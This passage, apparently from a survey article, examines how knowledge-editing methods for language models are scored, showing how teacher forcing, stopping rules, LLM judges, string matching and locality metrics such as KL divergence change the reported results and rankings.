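Writing rules by hand limits how many relations a benchmark can cover. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, instead used a program that finds regularities in DBpedia, and had a language model turn these into questions and answers. One of their examples changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian. By the rule

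spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

her husband should become Australian too. But the paper says only that spouses "typically" share a citizenship. Hobson's husband was John Profumo, a minister in the British government, and a well-informed person who learned that she was Australian would go on believing that he was British.

The generated questions have other faults. One asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, although it is attached to a rule about thumbnail images. Another item gives Cornell as the college where Sagan studied, but he taught there and studied at the University of Chicago.

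With constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large, word overlap with the expected answer was 24.58% for edited facts and 0.45% for their supposed consequences. For ROME on GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 16.36% and 8.67%. Knowledge Neurons, an older method, scored higher on consequences (14.26%) than on edited facts (1.34%) with GPT-2 XL, which Moteu Ngoli and colleagues consider a promising sign of generalization. More likely, the model could answer many of the consequence questions without the edits, almost all of which had failed. The other two methods also scored low on the edited facts, so these results provide little evidence about whether successful edits spread.

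### When the direct answer is enough

Because of these difficulties, a benchmark builder might ask only for the edited fact. This is reasonable for comparing how reliably two editing methods overwrite an answer. It may even be the best choice for false edits, since the direct question, its rewordings and versions that use the subject's aliases are among the few questions with undisputed answers. It is also enough for an operator correcting a fact on which little else depends, such as a shop's telephone number, if customers ask for the number itself and a separate test checks for damage elsewhere.

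A good score on direct questions is not enough when users are likely to approach the fact indirectly. After a change of prime minister, people will ask about the prime minister's spouse, party and age, often without asking who holds the office. Software that plans a trip to a company's headquarters may use the city without stating it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the six-layer edits scored 100% on CounterFact's direct prompts and 99.5% on rewordings, but the model still got most two-hop questions wrong.

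For these uses, testers can build a benchmark from real corrections and ask only about consequences that are certain and easy to look up. After correcting the Stern error, a tester could ask whether Horacio Coppola was ever married to Grete Stern, but should not ask for the year of the wedding, which was not part of the edit.

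## Experiments on how an edited model's answers are scored

Even when a benchmark asks only for the edited fact, the score depends on how the tester gets an answer from the model and marks it. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by scoring the same edits in two ways and then changing the settings one at a time.

### A wrong answer that scores 60%

Their illustration uses the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The edit target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the edited model begins its answer with "Beyoncé", the singer who made the song famous. With teacher forcing, the tester asks for one word at a time and supplies the correct words up to that point. (The illustration counts each word as one token, although real tokens are often shorter.)

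| Correct words supplied | Model's next word | Next word of the target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beyoncé | BC | No |
| BC | Jean | Jean | Yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | No |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | Yes |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | Yes |

The model scores 60% because three of the five words match, even though its answer starts with the wrong person. When it writes its own answer, "Beyoncé is the writer," it scores zero.

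The matching words are the ones that are easy to predict. Once the tester has supplied "BC Jean and Toby", a model that has read about the song can probably complete the surname, whether or not the edit worked. Results for an unedited model suggest how much this can raise a score. Gu, Huang and colleagues (*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 zsRE questions before any edit. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, 34.0% when an LLM judge marked its replies, and 18.1% when its own answer had to match the reference exactly.

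### The older protocol and WILD

Yang and colleagues divide any test of an edited model into four parts. They call the usual combination "synthetic evaluation" and their alternative WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding").

| Part | Older protocol | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question, as in the edit | An instruction to answer the question, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Autoregressive decoding |
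| Stopping point | The length of the edit target | A full stop, a line break or the model's own end-of-text marker |
| Metric | Share of tokens that match the target | LLM judge or exact match |

The older protocol uses the correct answer both to generate the reply and to decide where it stops, but the correct answer isn't available when someone asks a real question. The bare question and the token count are milder simplifications. WILD follows the procedure of a standard toolkit for testing language models on question answering. It uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each reply as "correct" or "incorrect", given the question and the target.

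Teacher forcing seems to have spread through shared code. Yang and colleagues found it in the code released with ROME and IKE and in the widely used EasyEdit toolkit. They list the HalluEditBench paper among those that inherited it. Teacher forcing probably explains much of why GRACE did so well on HalluEditBench and so badly on QAEdit. EasyEdit has since added WILD as an option.

### Results for single edits

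The main experiment tested six methods (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on three models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b). MEND does not work with Llama-3-8b, which left 17 combinations of method and model. The edits came from 10,000 records each of zsRE and CounterFact, and from the QAEdit questions that each model had failed. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage could not build up across edits. It does build up in sequential editing, where average reliability fell to around 10% after 1,000 edits.

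The table gives averages over the 17 combinations.

| Dataset | Reliability, older protocol (%) | Reliability, WILD (%) | Generalization, older protocol (%) | Generalization, WILD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Changing the protocol lowers reliability by 41 to 57 points, whereas changing the dataset moves it by less than 1 point under the older protocol and by at most 17 under WILD. The low scores on QAEdit are therefore mostly due to the scoring and less to the dataset's more ordinary questions. Even the 5-point gap between zsRE and QAEdit may have little to do with how the questions are worded, since the zsRE set includes some questions that the models could already answer.

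Rewording a QAEdit question lowers the score by 18 points under the older protocol but by only 4 under WILD. WILD's instruction already makes the test prompt differ from the edit prompt, so edits that depend on exact wording probably fail even with the original question. On CounterFact's rewordings, 5 of the 17 combinations of editing method and model scored higher under WILD than under the older protocol. ROME on Llama-3-8b, for example, went from 42.2% to 49.1%.

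The averages hide large differences between methods. The next table gives reliability on QAEdit, with the older protocol first and WILD second.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat (%) | Mistral-7b (%) | Llama-3-8b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 61.1 | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 → 33.3 | 90.3 → 54.4 | Not tested |
| ROME | 95.5 → 58.5 | 84.5 → 55.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 → 55.2 | 85.0 → 56.3 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
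| GRACE | 98.3 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 → 21.6 | 97.9 → 2.4 | 91.0 → 12.1 |

Under WILD, four of the six methods correct roughly half to two-thirds of a model's errors, although MEND does worse on Llama-2-7b-chat. The other two, GRACE and WISE, correct few errors and lower the average from 56.4% to 38.9%. No method scores close to 38.9% on every model.

The ranking of editors also changes. On Mistral-7b, GRACE and WISE rank second and third under the older protocol but last under WILD, while MEMIT rises from fifth to first. The two protocols therefore lack convergent validity, and the older scores can mislead even a reader who only wants to know which editor is better.

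Yang and colleagues left out retrieval baselines, which they acknowledge might do better on question answering. All the results come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Changing one setting at a time

To see which parts of the protocol matter, the team varied its settings on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 random QAEdit questions. The table combines their results into two sequences, one with the question alone and one with the instruction. Within each sequence, every row changes one setting from the row above. The first row is the older protocol and the last is WILD.

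| Input | Generation | Stopping point | Metric | FT-M (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Teacher forcing | Target length | Token match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Bare question | Autoregressive | Target length | Token match | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Bare question | Autoregressive | Target length | LLM judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
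| Bare question | Autoregressive | Natural | LLM judge | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Instruction | Teacher forcing | Target length | Token match | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Instruction | Autoregressive | Target length | Token match | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Instruction | Autoregressive | Target length | LLM judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Instruction | Autoregressive | Natural | LLM judge | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

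With the bare question, ROME's score drops only 1.8 points, from 98.5% to 96.7%, when the model generates its own answer, and FT-M's does not drop. This is expected, since the two procedures agree when the teacher-forced score is perfect. But when the model must also end the answer itself, ROME falls from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M from 100.0% to 20.2%.

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. In their results with the bare question, revealing the content adds little to the score for any of the five methods except WISE, while revealing the length adds much more for all five. Researchers could therefore drop teacher forcing, continue to cut answers at the target's length, and still report almost the same near-perfect scores.

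The content leak has a larger effect when the prompt includes the instruction. Switching to autoregressive decoding then lowers ROME's score by 8 points, FT-M's by 14 and WISE's by 25. With the instruction, the model assigns a lower probability to its first token, and a wrong first token usually makes the rest of the answer wrong.

The instruction makes the correct answer less likely to appear at all, but it also helps the model finish. For FT-M, adding it lowers the judged score at target length from 100.0% to 75.1% and raises the score under natural stopping from 20.2% to 52.8%. The instruction is one line asking the model to answer the question, with labels marking the question and the place for the answer. A deployed assistant would usually have much longer instructions, and Yang and colleagues expect richer or hostile prompts to lower the scores further, though they did not test this.

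GRACE fails for a different reason from the others. With the instruction, it scores 0.3% even when the tester cuts the answer at the right length, so the model hardly ever gives a correct answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GRACE and WISE mainly to errors that the model adds after a correct answer, which fits WISE's drop from 48.2% to 10.8% when the model chooses where to stop, but not GRACE's result. GRACE acts only on questions that closely match a stored one, and one added line is apparently enough to prevent a match, so the model behaves as if it had not been edited. GRACE's 41.2% under teacher forcing with the instruction is probably close to what the unedited model would score, even though that model had answered most of these questions wrongly.

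The last row should roughly reproduce the main experiment's Llama-3-8b results, but ROME scores 55.6% in this table and 69.1% in the main experiment, and MEMIT scores 52.9% and 64.9%. With 3,000 random questions, chance could explain a difference of 1 or 2 points, so some other setting must have differed. The steps within the table are still comparable, but their exact sizes are less certain than the decimal places imply.

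### Correct answers that run on

The largest drop in the table comes from replies that begin with the correct answer and then add more text. Yang and colleagues sort the extra text into three kinds and give an example of each. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, another gave the target, Mary Kom, and added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, where the target was "April 1st", the model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

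Whether such a reply is a failed edit depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The repeated Röntgen is evidence that the edit installed the new answer, but also that the model doesn't stop after giving it. The editing data may be part of the cause, because QAEdit's targets are bare names without a full stop. Training on them probably teaches the model to write the name but not to stop there. In the April Fools' reply, however, the extra words change the meaning and give the user a wrong answer.

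The judge does not separate these cases. Its instructions give a reply that repeats the correct names three times as an example of an incorrect answer. Part of the drop under natural stopping therefore comes from a rule that the testers chose. They do not report how often each kind of extra text occurs, so readers cannot work out how much of the drop comes from harmless repetition.

Models that haven't been trained for conversation, such as Mistral-7b, often continue past the end of an answer, whether or not they have been edited. But Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta tuned for dialogue, scores about the same on QAEdit under WILD, averaging 38.5% against 37.8% for Mistral-7b. As a control, testers could give the unedited model questions it can answer, with the same prompt and stopping rule, to see how often it continues past the answer without any edit.

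Someone running a service could remove some of the extra text. Software can easily detect a repeated name, and could show users only the first line or sentence. It could not cut the reply at the right word, because the length of the right answer would be unknown. The two judged scores with the instruction are therefore rough limits on the accuracy such a service could reach. ROME's lower score, 55.6%, counts every overrun that the judge rejected as a failure, while its higher score, 78.3%, ignores everything after the target's length. The higher score can be slightly too low, since a reply that opens with "The song was written by" would fail at that length even if the right names followed.

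Both limits are well below 98.5%. Even if every overrun were just a harmless failure to stop, ROME would still have failed to produce the correct answer to about a fifth of the questions, and FT-M to a quarter.

Yang and colleagues treat this as a problem for editing methods to solve, and suggest that a model might stop when it becomes uncertain about the next token. That would improve the replies without changing how well the edit installs the fact, so it would be useful for papers to report both scores, one with replies cut off at the target's length and one where the model stops on its own.

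### How far to trust the judge

Gu and colleagues object to using an LLM judge in these conditions. Edit targets usually have fewer than 5 tokens, while the outputs can have up to 512, and they argue that comparing texts of such different lengths biases the judge. They also point out that judging is expensive and depends heavily on how the judge's prompt is worded.

Their results show that the choice matters. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses a trained component to turn each edit request into a weight change, and UltraEdit uses a formula.

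| Editor | Teacher forcing (%) | Exact match without teacher forcing (%) | LLM judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Exact match is normally the stricter test because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The judge's score is higher than the exact-match score for AlphaEdit, as expected, but 13.6 points lower for RLEdit. A competent judge should accept a reply if the entire reply is identical to the reference, so the two RLEdit scores are probably based on different texts, either because the judge was given a longer output or because its prompt included an instruction. Bias in the judge could also contribute, but these figures can't separate the causes. All three scores rank the editors in the same order.

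Yang and colleagues compared their judge with exact match on answers cut to the target's length. With the instruction, the two scores never differed by more than about 3 points. This suggests the judge is reliable on short answers, but the comparison doesn't cover the long answers that the objection is about. ROME's drop from 95.4% to 47.8% depends entirely on how GPT-4o-mini handled the extra text.

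Pohl and colleagues compared automatic scoring with human ratings, using two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The raters read the edited models' responses to 200 test questions and decided whether the first answer in each response was correct. For 24-token responses from GPT-J, a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the raters in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. A judge based on the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed in only 63% to 76%. So a fairly capable judge can score responses well when they are several times longer than the target, but 24 tokens is still far fewer than 512, and the study did not include GPT-4o-mini.

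The raters also had a different task from the judge in WILD. Under their guidelines, a response was correct if it gave "Roanoke River" and then continued with questions and answers about other subjects. Four possible replies to the question about Grete Stern's husband show how the rules differ. Juan Pérez is an invented name.

| Reply | Exact match on the whole reply | String match | Judge with the prompt of Yang and colleagues | First answer only, as for the raters of Pohl and colleagues |
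|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horacio Coppola | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stern was married to Horacio Coppola | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Juan Pérez, a friend of Horacio Coppola | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

String match, the rule in the third column, checks whether the target appears anywhere in the generated text. MQuAKE and RippleEdits both use it. It takes little compute and works on full sentences, but it accepts any text that contains the target, even if the model didn't offer it as its answer.

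### False matches in long answers

Pohl and colleagues used hand ratings to check string matching directly. Each edited model generated 64 tokens per question. They then chose 150 questions for which at least one editor produced the target only in the second half of the text, and 50 for which the target appeared early or not at all.

String matching rarely missed a correct answer as long as the model wrote at least 10 tokens. It more often accepted a wrong one, especially when the model wrote more than about 30 tokens. In one case, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the target was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, listed his offices, and later said he was born in Rome, which was counted as a success. Another question asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries. The model answered "Lithium" at once, but the search missed it because of the capital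 letter. The answer was marked correct only because the model later mentioned "lithium salts".

False matches affect some editors more than others. The retrieval baseline gained more from longer outputs than did a simpler editor that puts all the edits in the prompt, and the ratings suggest that the extra gain came from false matches. Pohl and colleagues could not determine why. They suspected that the retrieval baseline produced more varied text, but on MQuAKE its text was less varied and it still gained from false matches.

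One of their sample responses suggests another way an answer could pass string matching. Asked which network *Running Mates* premiered on, GPT-2 XL answered "HBO", then listed several unrelated false facts in the style of edit statements, and finally wrote that *Running Mates* debuted on CBS, the target answer. If stored edits were in the prompt, the model may have imitated them until it produced the right one. String matching would pass this response, although a user would have read "HBO" first.

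The team deliberately drew three-quarters of the sample from late matches, which are a small minority of all items. The ratings show how false matches arise, but the share of false matches in the sample is a poor guide to how many there are in a typical benchmark score. At the 20 tokens Pohl and colleagues used in their main comparison, false matches should be a limited problem.

### Scoring rules that change the winner

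That main comparison used 2,048 items from each of four benchmarks, and each editor made 16 edits at once. The table gives the results for GPT-J. "Token match" is the average under teacher forcing, and "more probable" counts a success when the model assigns the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative. The scores cover all of a benchmark's test questions, including some whose answers should stay the same.

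| Benchmark | Scoring | Retrieval (%) | All edits in prompt (%) | MEMIT (%) | LoRA (%) | Unedited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Token match | 36.5 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| CounterFact | More probable | 80.0 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| CounterFact | String match | 50.5 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| MQuAKE | Token match | 33.0 | 34.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| MQuAKE | String match | 21.3 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
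| RippleEdits | Token match | 62.1 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 35.3 |
| RippleEdits | String match | 50.0 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 53.7 | 54.3 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT ranks first of the four editors when the test compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, which is the benchmark's own rule and the one MEMIT's developers used. It ranks third under string match and last under token match. The same pattern appears on GPT-2 XL. A likely reason is that MEMIT often makes the new answer more probable than the old one without making it the model's most probable answer.

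On RippleEdits, the unedited model scores higher than all four editors under string match. This can happen because the benchmark includes questions about facts that the edit should not change, and it selects ones that the model answered correctly before editing. The unedited model therefore passes all of them. Under token match, the same model scores far below all four editors, so the scoring rule alone can determine whether editing appears to help or harm.

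The result also depends on making 16 edits at once. When Pohl and colleagues made one edit at a time, both prompt-based editors scored 72.9% on RippleEdits under string match and LoRA scored 57.5%, all above the unedited model's 54.3%. Only MEMIT still scored below the unedited model, at 46.3%. With 16 stored edits, the retrieval baseline adds four sentences to every question, and most of them are irrelevant.

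For most other combinations, the two rules gave similar rankings. On zsRE, for example, putting all the edits in the prompt ranked first under both rules for both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. These models are small and old, and Pohl and colleagues describe their study as preliminary. Their results suggest that close rankings can change with the scoring rule, so a lead of 2 or 3 points under one rule is weak evidence that an editor is better.

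### Which protocol papers used in 2026

Yang and colleagues posted the final version of their paper in May 2025. Four papers from 2026 differ in how much they have changed their scoring, but four are too few to estimate how common each practice is.

In April, Gu and colleagues reported results from teacher forcing, exact match and an LLM judge together. In September, Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, reported results from both teacher forcing and autoregressive decoding for every method, citing Yang and colleagues as the reason for using both. They edited two models one fact at a time, using the corrected version of MQuAKE, and tested them after all the edits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with autoregressive decoding. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 98.6% and 20.1%.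 The reliability of their own method, GLIME, fell much less on Qwen, from 95.8% to 77.2%. With teacher forcing alone, AlphaEdit would have looked slightly better than GLIME on Qwen.

Some of Jung and colleagues' scores were higher with autoregressive decoding than with teacher forcing. On reworded questions, for example, GLIME on Qwen scored 71.6% with teacher forcing and 81.2% with autoregressive decoding. An answer that reproduced the target from its first token would also get full marks under teacher forcing, so the higher score must include replies that give the answer later or in other words. They used a form of string matching, which would accept such replies. Autoregressive scores from different papers are therefore not automatically comparable. Jung and colleagues also rank the methods by an overall average that still includes the teacher-forced scores.

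In *HiEdit* (April 2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues kept the older measures, token match on zsRE and probability comparison on CounterFact. But they criticized the probability comparison and rescored some of their CounterFact results by whether each token of the target ranked first. The table gives reliability on Llama-3-8B after 8,000 sequential edits.

| Method | New answer more probable than old (%) | Target tokens ranked first (%) |
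|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2 | 0.3 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 |

Fine-tuning appears to succeed on two-thirds of the edits under the first rule and on almost none under the second. AlphaEdit drops from first place to third. AlphaEdit extends MEMIT, so this drop agrees with what Pohl and colleagues found on older models with far fewer edits. The second rule is stricter but still uses the older protocol's token match. The scores might fall again if the models had to write and finish their own answers.

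The single-edit scores in *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, June 2026) most likely come from teacher forcing, or from answers cut at the length of the target. The paper counts an edit as reliable if the model's output equals the target. That definition allows output generated with or without teacher forcing, and the code builds on EasyEdit, which offers both. But after a single zsRE edit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *LOKI* reports 99% for ROME and WISE and 100% for GRACE. These scores are closer to those Yang and colleagues got on the closely related Llama-3-8b under the older protocol (99.6% for ROME, 85.9% for WISE and 99.9% for GRACE) than under WILD (82.0%, 9.1% and 3.6%).

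## Experiments on how unintended changes are measured

An editing method can correct a model's answer to one question while changing other answers that should stay the same. Locality scores are meant to detect these changes, but the usual ones share some faults with reliability scores.

### The usual locality scores

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the usual scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* with an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The locality question is "Where does Mike work?", because Mike also works at the Illinois Institute and the edit should not affect him.

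Write *q* for this question, *y* for the reference answer (which has *n* tokens, y₁ to yₙ), y_new for the edit target, f′(q) for the edited model's answer and P′ for its probabilities. The three scores for one question are:

Exact match: 1[f′(q) = y]

Token match: (1/n) Σₜ 1[yₜ = argmax_w P′(w | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Pairwise score: 1[P′(y | q) > P′(y_new | q)]

Exact match requires the model to write only "Illinois Institute of Technology". Token match uses teacher forcing and gives partial credit. The pairwise score only requires the model to assign a higher probability to the Illinois answer than to the Massachusetts one. Papers usually report token match on zsRE and the pairwise score on CounterFact, where Meng and colleagues introduced that score.

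All three use a reference answer, whereas the formal definition of locality compares the edited model with the unedited one. *MuEdit* (November 2026) still uses a reference answer, and counts a locality question as passed if that answer ranks first.

### Passing without knowing the answer

Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from each dataset before any edit. GPT-5 nano judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Liu and colleagues then computed the usual scores separately for the questions where the response agreed and those where it did not.

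| Dataset | Model's response | Share of questions (%) | Exact match (%) | Token match (%) | Pairwise score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agrees with reference | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 | – |
| zsRE | Disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 | – |
| CounterFact | Agrees with reference | 51 | 35.7 | – | 97.6 |
| CounterFact | Disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | – | 81.2 |

On zsRE, token match is almost the same whether or not the model knows the fact. Later tokens are easy to guess from earlier ones, as they are in reliability tests. If the Humphrey edit spreads to Mike and the edited model now begins its answer with "Massachusetts", only that first word counts as wrong. The model probably still scores 75% (counting words as tokens), even though the edit has caused the damage the test should detect.

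The 40.6% is also low for facts the model knows. A chat model often answers in a sentence, so its score drops when the reference answer is only a name. That would explain why exact match is near zero even where the judge accepted the answer.

Guessable tokens probably explain less of the 81.2% on CounterFact, where many answers are a single city or language. The pairwise score compares only two answers, so a model can pass by rating Illinois above Massachusetts even if it places Mike at Stanford. Liu and colleagues add that some answers are more common phrases, which makes them more probable after any question.

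An unedited model has perfect locality by definition, so a high score before editing is not a fault in itself. But the model already answers two-thirds of the zsRE questions incorrectly, so an edit can't make it lose a correct answer on them. If an edit changed its answer about Mike from "Stanford" to "Harvard", exact match would be zero and the pairwise score could be perfect both before and after the edit.

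### Comparing the model before and after the edit

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answer. They take the model's probabilities for the next token at the end of the question, before and after the edit, and measure how far apart they are. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

Here P(w) is the probability of token *w* before the edit, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit. Because a KL value is hard to interpret, they add a percentage, the top-*k* overlap. If S_k is the set of the *k* most probable tokens before the edit and S′_k the set afterwards, then

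overlap = |S_k ∩ S′_k| / k

Suppose only three words could begin the answer about Mike. The table shows two invented edits, with KL in natural logarithms.

| | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Stanford | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Massachusetts | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Pairwise score | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
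| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% | 100% |

For edit A, the KL divergence is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.25) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.35) = 0.22. The edit makes Massachusetts almost as likely as Illinois for Mike, although the model would still answer Illinois. After edit B, it would answer Stanford. The pairwise score doesn't detect either change. Top-2 overlap doesn't detect the change from edit B because it ignores the order of the tokens, so it helps that Liu and colleagues report overlap for *k* = 1, 5 and 10.

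### Strengthening the preservation penalty

To compare the metrics, the team used a setting inside MEMIT. MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum makes the layer with weights *W* return the new values mᵢ for the edited facts' keys kᵢ. The second penalizes any change in the layer's output for the keys kⱼ of knowledge that should stay the same. Increasing λ strengthens this penalty, so scores on a good locality metric should improve. The usual value of λ is 15,000. Liu and colleagues tried five values, each time making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch.

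| λ | CounterFact: pairwise score (%) | KL | Top-1 overlap (%) | zsRE: token match (%) | KL | Top-1 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
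| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, weakening the penalty across its whole range moves the pairwise score by less than 3 points but lowers top-1 overlap by more than 20. At the usual penalty setting, editing changes the model's most probable first token on nearly a quarter of the locality questions. Token match on zsRE is misleading, because every edited model scores higher than the unedited one.

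The case against the pairwise score is weaker than the one against token match. The pairwise score put the CounterFact settings in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it ordered them perfectly and fell from 85.8% before editing to 68.5% under the weakest penalty. The comparison also favours the new metrics by design. The penalty limits how much a layer's output changes, and KL divergence measures how much the final output changes, so the two should agree whether or not the changes matter.

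The choice of metric also affects which editor looks safest. Liu and colleagues compared ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On zsRE, AdaEdit had the highest token match (48.0%, against 43.3% for MEMIT) but a top-1 overlap of only 13.8%, against 46.0% for MEMIT. By top-1 overlap, the ten editors ranked in almost the same order on both datasets (correlation 0.97). The correlation for the usual scores was −0.09, but some disagreement is unsurprising because the usual score is pairwise on one dataset and token match on the other. For exact match, which they computed on both datasets, the correlation was 0.28.

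A locality score, however it is measured, means little without a reliability score, because an editor that does nothing has perfect overlap. On CounterFact, WISE kept 97.7% of the top tokens, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded.

### Changes that do no harm

A shift in the probabilities does not necessarily harm a user. If a model used to begin its answer with "Mike works at the Illinois Institute" and now begins with "Illinois", the first token has changed and the KL divergence may be large, but the answer is the same. An edit that happens to correct a wrong answer to another question also counts as a loss of locality.

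Many of the changes measured on zsRE are probably harmless. At the usual penalty, exact match on the locality questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2% as top-1 overlap fell to 43.6%. The most likely reason is that 2,000 edits with short targets made the model answer with a bare name more often. Few users would object to this, but it shows that the edits affected far more than the chosen facts.

The measures can also miss real harm because they cover only the first token of the answer. For example, they can miss a change from "University of Michigan" to "University of Chicago", where only the third word differs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their metrics as more informative than the usual ones, but not definitive.

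KL divergence and overlap therefore work best as a quick warning that something has changed. To find out whether users would be worse off, a tester could take questions that the unedited model answers correctly, have the edited model write full answers, and count how many are now wrong. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses both measures to supplement the older scores.

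### Mentioning the edited subject first

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues had already used KL divergence in their 2023 paper *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, alongside a harder set of locality prompts called CounterFact+. They had noticed that an edit could affect unrelated text when the prompt mentioned the edit's subject. For example, after a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, GPT-2 medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt mentioned the Louvre first.

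CounterFact+ puts the edited statement before each ordinary locality prompt. When an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model should still prefer French. The table gives pairwise scores for GPT-J after single edits. FT-L is the constrained version of fine-tuning.

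| Editor | CounterFact (%) | CounterFact+ (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

The unedited model's drop shows that the added sentence is misleading by itself, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent words. Roughly 20 points of each drop are therefore not due to editing. Editing accounts for the other 26 points or so for ROME and about 22 for MEMIT, almost none of which appeared with the original prompts. The ranking also reverses, with MEMIT best on CounterFact and FT-L best on CounterFact+.

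The weakness could matter in conversation, because people mention one subject and then ask about another. But they rarely state the edited fact in full just before asking. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test dialogue or any model larger than GPT-J.

### What a small locality set can miss

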